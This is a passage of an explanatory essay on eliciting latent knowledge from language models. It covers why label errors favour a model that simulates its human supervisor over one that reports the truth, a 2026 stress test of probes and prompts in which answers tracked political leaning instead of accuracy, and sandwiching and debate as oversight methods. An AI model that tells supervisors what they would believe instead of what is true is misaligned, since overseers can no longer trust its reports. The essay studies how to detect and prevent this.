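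Mistakes in the labels make training favor the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and are fooled in five of them, and each method gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. The simulator predicts the five mistakes, while the translator gives each mistaken label a probability of 1%. The translator's loss is therefore higher by log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, on each of these labels, and by about 33 bits in total. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that perfect labels don't solve the problem, because they only remove the simulator's advantage.

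Supervisors can rule out some simulators by labeling questions that most people get wrong, such as why summer is warmer than winter. This replaces a simulated member of the public with a simulated expert. That is an improvement, but it can't distinguish the best experts' opinion from the truth where those experts are wrong.

The experiments with weak supervisors probably understate this difficulty. Burns and colleagues found that larger students were less likely to repeat their supervisors' mistakes. But those mistakes came from small models, and pretraining had not specifically prepared the students to predict them. A model learns a great deal about human mistakes from human text, so it may imitate a human supervisor much more easily.

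### Stress tests in 2026

The vault is imaginary, but researchers can test whether real methods pick out the truth when the data contains something else they could pick out instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights. The team included members of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and of Anthropic's fellowship program.

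The paper argues that earlier tests were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature of the data, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer the model could work out. It introduces datasets without these advantages and uses them to compare the following methods.

| Method | Uses easy labels | Uses unlabeled hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | No | No |
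| Prompt with randomly labeled examples | No | Yes |
| Prompt with labels that the model produces and revises over several rounds | No | Yes |
| CCS probe | No | Yes |
| PCA probe, which finds where the activations for the two possible answers differ most | No | Yes |
| Probe trained on comparisons between numbers | Yes | No |
| Probe trained with both CCS and the number comparisons | Yes | Yes |
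| Combinations of 128 or 256 probes | In some versions | In most versions |

They also tested a single random probe, as well as prompts and probes with correct labels for the hard task, to find out what was possible.

**Prominent features other than truth.** In one test, Canavan and colleagues had the model choose the better of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. They added a note that a professor had given the answer in one of the solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. It usually fell by less than 5 points when they changed the punctuation of one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its verb tense. They suggest that the professor's opinion was more prominent in the model's activations than the other changes were.

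A more serious failure occurred when the methods judged whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct. Except for the combinations of PCA probes, every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, even though the prompt asked explicitly about factual correctness.

The probe trained on number comparisons also failed this test. It was trained to tell true comparisons from false ones, but it never had to separate truth from political leaning, because number comparisons have no political leaning. Training on easy data can't rule out a competing feature that appears only in the hard data.

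**Unequal numbers of true and false examples.** People who look for malicious code mostly have examples of harmless code. Canavan and colleagues therefore tested the methods on series of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the unlabeled training examples were safe, every method had an AUROC of 0.75 or lower except the probe trained on number comparisons, which reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight model.

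That is an impressive result for easy supervision, since number comparisons contain no information about malware. The probe also had an advantage over the other methods because it didn't train on the unbalanced examples. With the 8-billion-weight model, though, it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

Unequal numbers of true and false examples may also be a problem for Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which Canavan and colleagues didn't test. The loss sets its cutoff so that the student counts exactly half of each batch as true. That is reasonable for the balanced language datasets but would be badly wrong for a collection of programs in which one in a hundred is malicious.

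**Questions without a definite answer.** The last test mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political value judgments, such as whether the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental right. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores, and value judgments scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this by

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

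where half of the weight in the denominator goes to each kind of question. If mathematics and politics have the same average score and both have a variance of 4, relative confidence is 2/4 = 50%. If the variance for politics falls to 0.25, it rises to 2/2.125, or about 94%.

No method that worked without labels for the hard task reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues give two reasons in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. Others treated opinions as facts, and the prompt with self-produced labels marked all the liberal answers as correct.

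The researchers conclude that no technique was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining easy labels with unsupervised methods, or combining many probes, sometimes helped but didn't fix the problems.

These tests used only prompts and probes, so they don't show how a model would do after fine-tuning on easy questions. The models also had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning, which is a disadvantage on GSM8K. Number comparisons are very different from the hard tasks, and a probe trained on easy examples from the same subject might do better. In preliminary tests, adding easy statements on other topics made little difference. Despite these limits, the political result is worrying, because real questions often mix facts with politics, and a supervisor can't list every feature that these methods might pick up instead of the truth.

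### What elicitation and teaching imply for supervisors

If easy labels draw out what a model already knows, supervisors need few of them. They should spend their effort on making the labels correct and on choosing questions that separate the truth from similar concepts. The model's earlier training still limits its performance. If easy labels teach the model new skills, supervisors need enough examples to cover the skills that hard questions require, and some of those skills may appear only in hard questions.

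Under either explanation, supervisors can't measure a model's accuracy on questions they can't answer. Grading by their own judgment can be worse than not grading at all. Suppose people are right about 70% of a set of hard yes/no questions. One version of a model gives its own best answer and is right 90% of the time, while another always gives the answer people would give. If the first version's mistakes are unrelated to people's, it agrees with people on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the questions. People would therefore score the more accurate version at 66% and the imitator at 100%.

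Canavan and colleagues warn that this could keep failures hidden. Their example is using unsupervised methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method that had learned the wrong feature might pass every test people could run and then fail catastrophically.

One partial solution is called sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model on questions they can't answer, and experts who know the answers then check the results. This can show that a method works beyond the supervisors' knowledge, but not beyond the experts' knowledge, where a model that imitates experts would start to go wrong.

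If easy labels mostly teach models new things rather than draw out what they already know, people need hard labels or a substitute for them. Mallen and colleagues mention two possible substitutes: giving human graders AI assistants, and having AI systems debate each other in front of human judges. Sun and colleagues had some success with a third, using reward models trained on easy problems to choose among solutions to harder ones. In mathematics, a program can check proofs without human judgment, but writing proofs in a form it accepts can be very laborious. Epoch AI describes an 18-page proof that became 1.2 million lines of code.

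These substitutes would be useful even if easy labels only draw out what the model already knows, because they can be used to check whether the model's answers are true. Elicitation reduces the number of hard labels needed for training much more than the number needed for testing.

### Reasons for optimism

Christiano and colleagues looked for any case in which training could fail, however unlikely, so they showed only that a model could learn to simulate its supervisor. They consider it possible that direct translation is the most natural way for a model to answer, because the model already has to understand the situation to make its predictions, while a simulator also has to work out what a person would think. This hope is reasonable, but the extra work may be small because a language model has already learned to predict people during pretraining. They also considered several ways to make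 training favor honest answers and found possible failures in each.

The knowledge that supervisors need may also be fairly simple. They need to know whether someone fooled the camera, not how. Burns and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. The model may represent such basic facts clearly even when its actions are too complicated for people to follow. This makes the first premise easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why the model would report those facts.

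Burns and colleagues addressed this by looking for properties that true answers should have and that researchers can test without labels. True answers should sometimes disagree with a mistaken supervisor, should be consistent with one another, and should come from concepts that are already prominent in the model, so that training doesn't have to change it much. Prominence looks less promising after the later stress tests, in which political leaning was more prominent than factual accuracy. Those tests covered only simple kinds of consistency, however. A model that imitates people might contradict itself under more detailed questioning, because people's beliefs aren't fully consistent.

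Using larger models may also help. The probe trained on number comparisons detected malicious commands much better in the 70-billion-weight model than in the smaller one, and Marks and Tegmark's truth directions generalized well in large models. But larger models should also be better at predicting people, so greater size could strengthen both the truthful answer and its main competitor, the answer people would give.

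Finally, people may not need to directly supervise a model much more capable than they are. They could supervise one that is slightly more capable, use it to supervise a slightly more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this with a series of chess models, and it worked considerably better than having the smallest model supervise the largest. In preliminary experiments, it helped only slightly on the language datasets and not at all on predicting human preferences.
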